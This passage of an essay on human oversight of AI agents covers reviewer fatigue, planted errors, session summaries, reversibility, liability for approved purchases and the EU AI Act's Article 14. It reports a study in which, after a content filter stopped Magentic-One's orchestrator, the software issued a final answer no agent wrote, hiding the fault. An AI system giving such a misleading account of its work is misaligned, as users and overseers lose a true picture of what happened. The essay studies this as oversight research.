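An employer could look for signs of fatigue in reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If they miss errors, the employer could give them a break or change reviewers. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Revealing each planted error afterwards should reduce that problem and give reviewers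 feedback they usually lack. Planted errors also take reviewers' time, so they make more sense for a company's staff than for a family.

A summary helps a user who has been away. ParallelPilot's dashboard made it easier for developers to resume a session, but Long and colleagues recommend pairing the overview with a quick way back to the underlying evidence. The most useful line for the parent would probably be about what the agent has assumed since they left.

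Mistakes take less time to fix when actions are reversible. If the parent could fix a mistake in 2 minutes instead of 10, leaving the agent alone would take 7.6 minutes of their time instead of 10. But Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or rule that the restored agent would have followed again.

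### Who answers for an error the user approved?

Google holds users responsible for what Gemini does. Consumer law may limit such terms, and it differs between countries.

Holding the user responsible seems fair if the approval request clearly showed the membership level and the total, and the parent approved the wrong membership. It seems much less fair if the agent misdescribed the purchase, or if this was the fortieth request that day. Bainbridge considered monitoring one of the worst types of job because it is boring and carries great responsibility, yet gives people no chance to build the skills they need to do it well. A company that relies on the user's approval as a safeguard should at least have to make the important facts easy to see.

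It can also be hard to tell what went wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, the predecessor of Magentic-UI, and found that in 26 of them a content filter had stopped the orchestrator and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. Human labellers had blamed a different agent in 21 of these 26 cases. They were looking for the decisive mistake, so some of their labels may be defensible, but a user who saw only the final answer would be unlikely to find the fault.

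Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice problems, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine, and the evidence on attention suggests that awareness won't be enough.

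High-risk systems include those for listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and safety components in some regulated products, such as lifts. A 2026 amendment delayed the start of the duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for the products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A browser agent that checks the price of aquarium passes would fall outside Article 14, while one that an employer uses to filter job applications would probably be covered.
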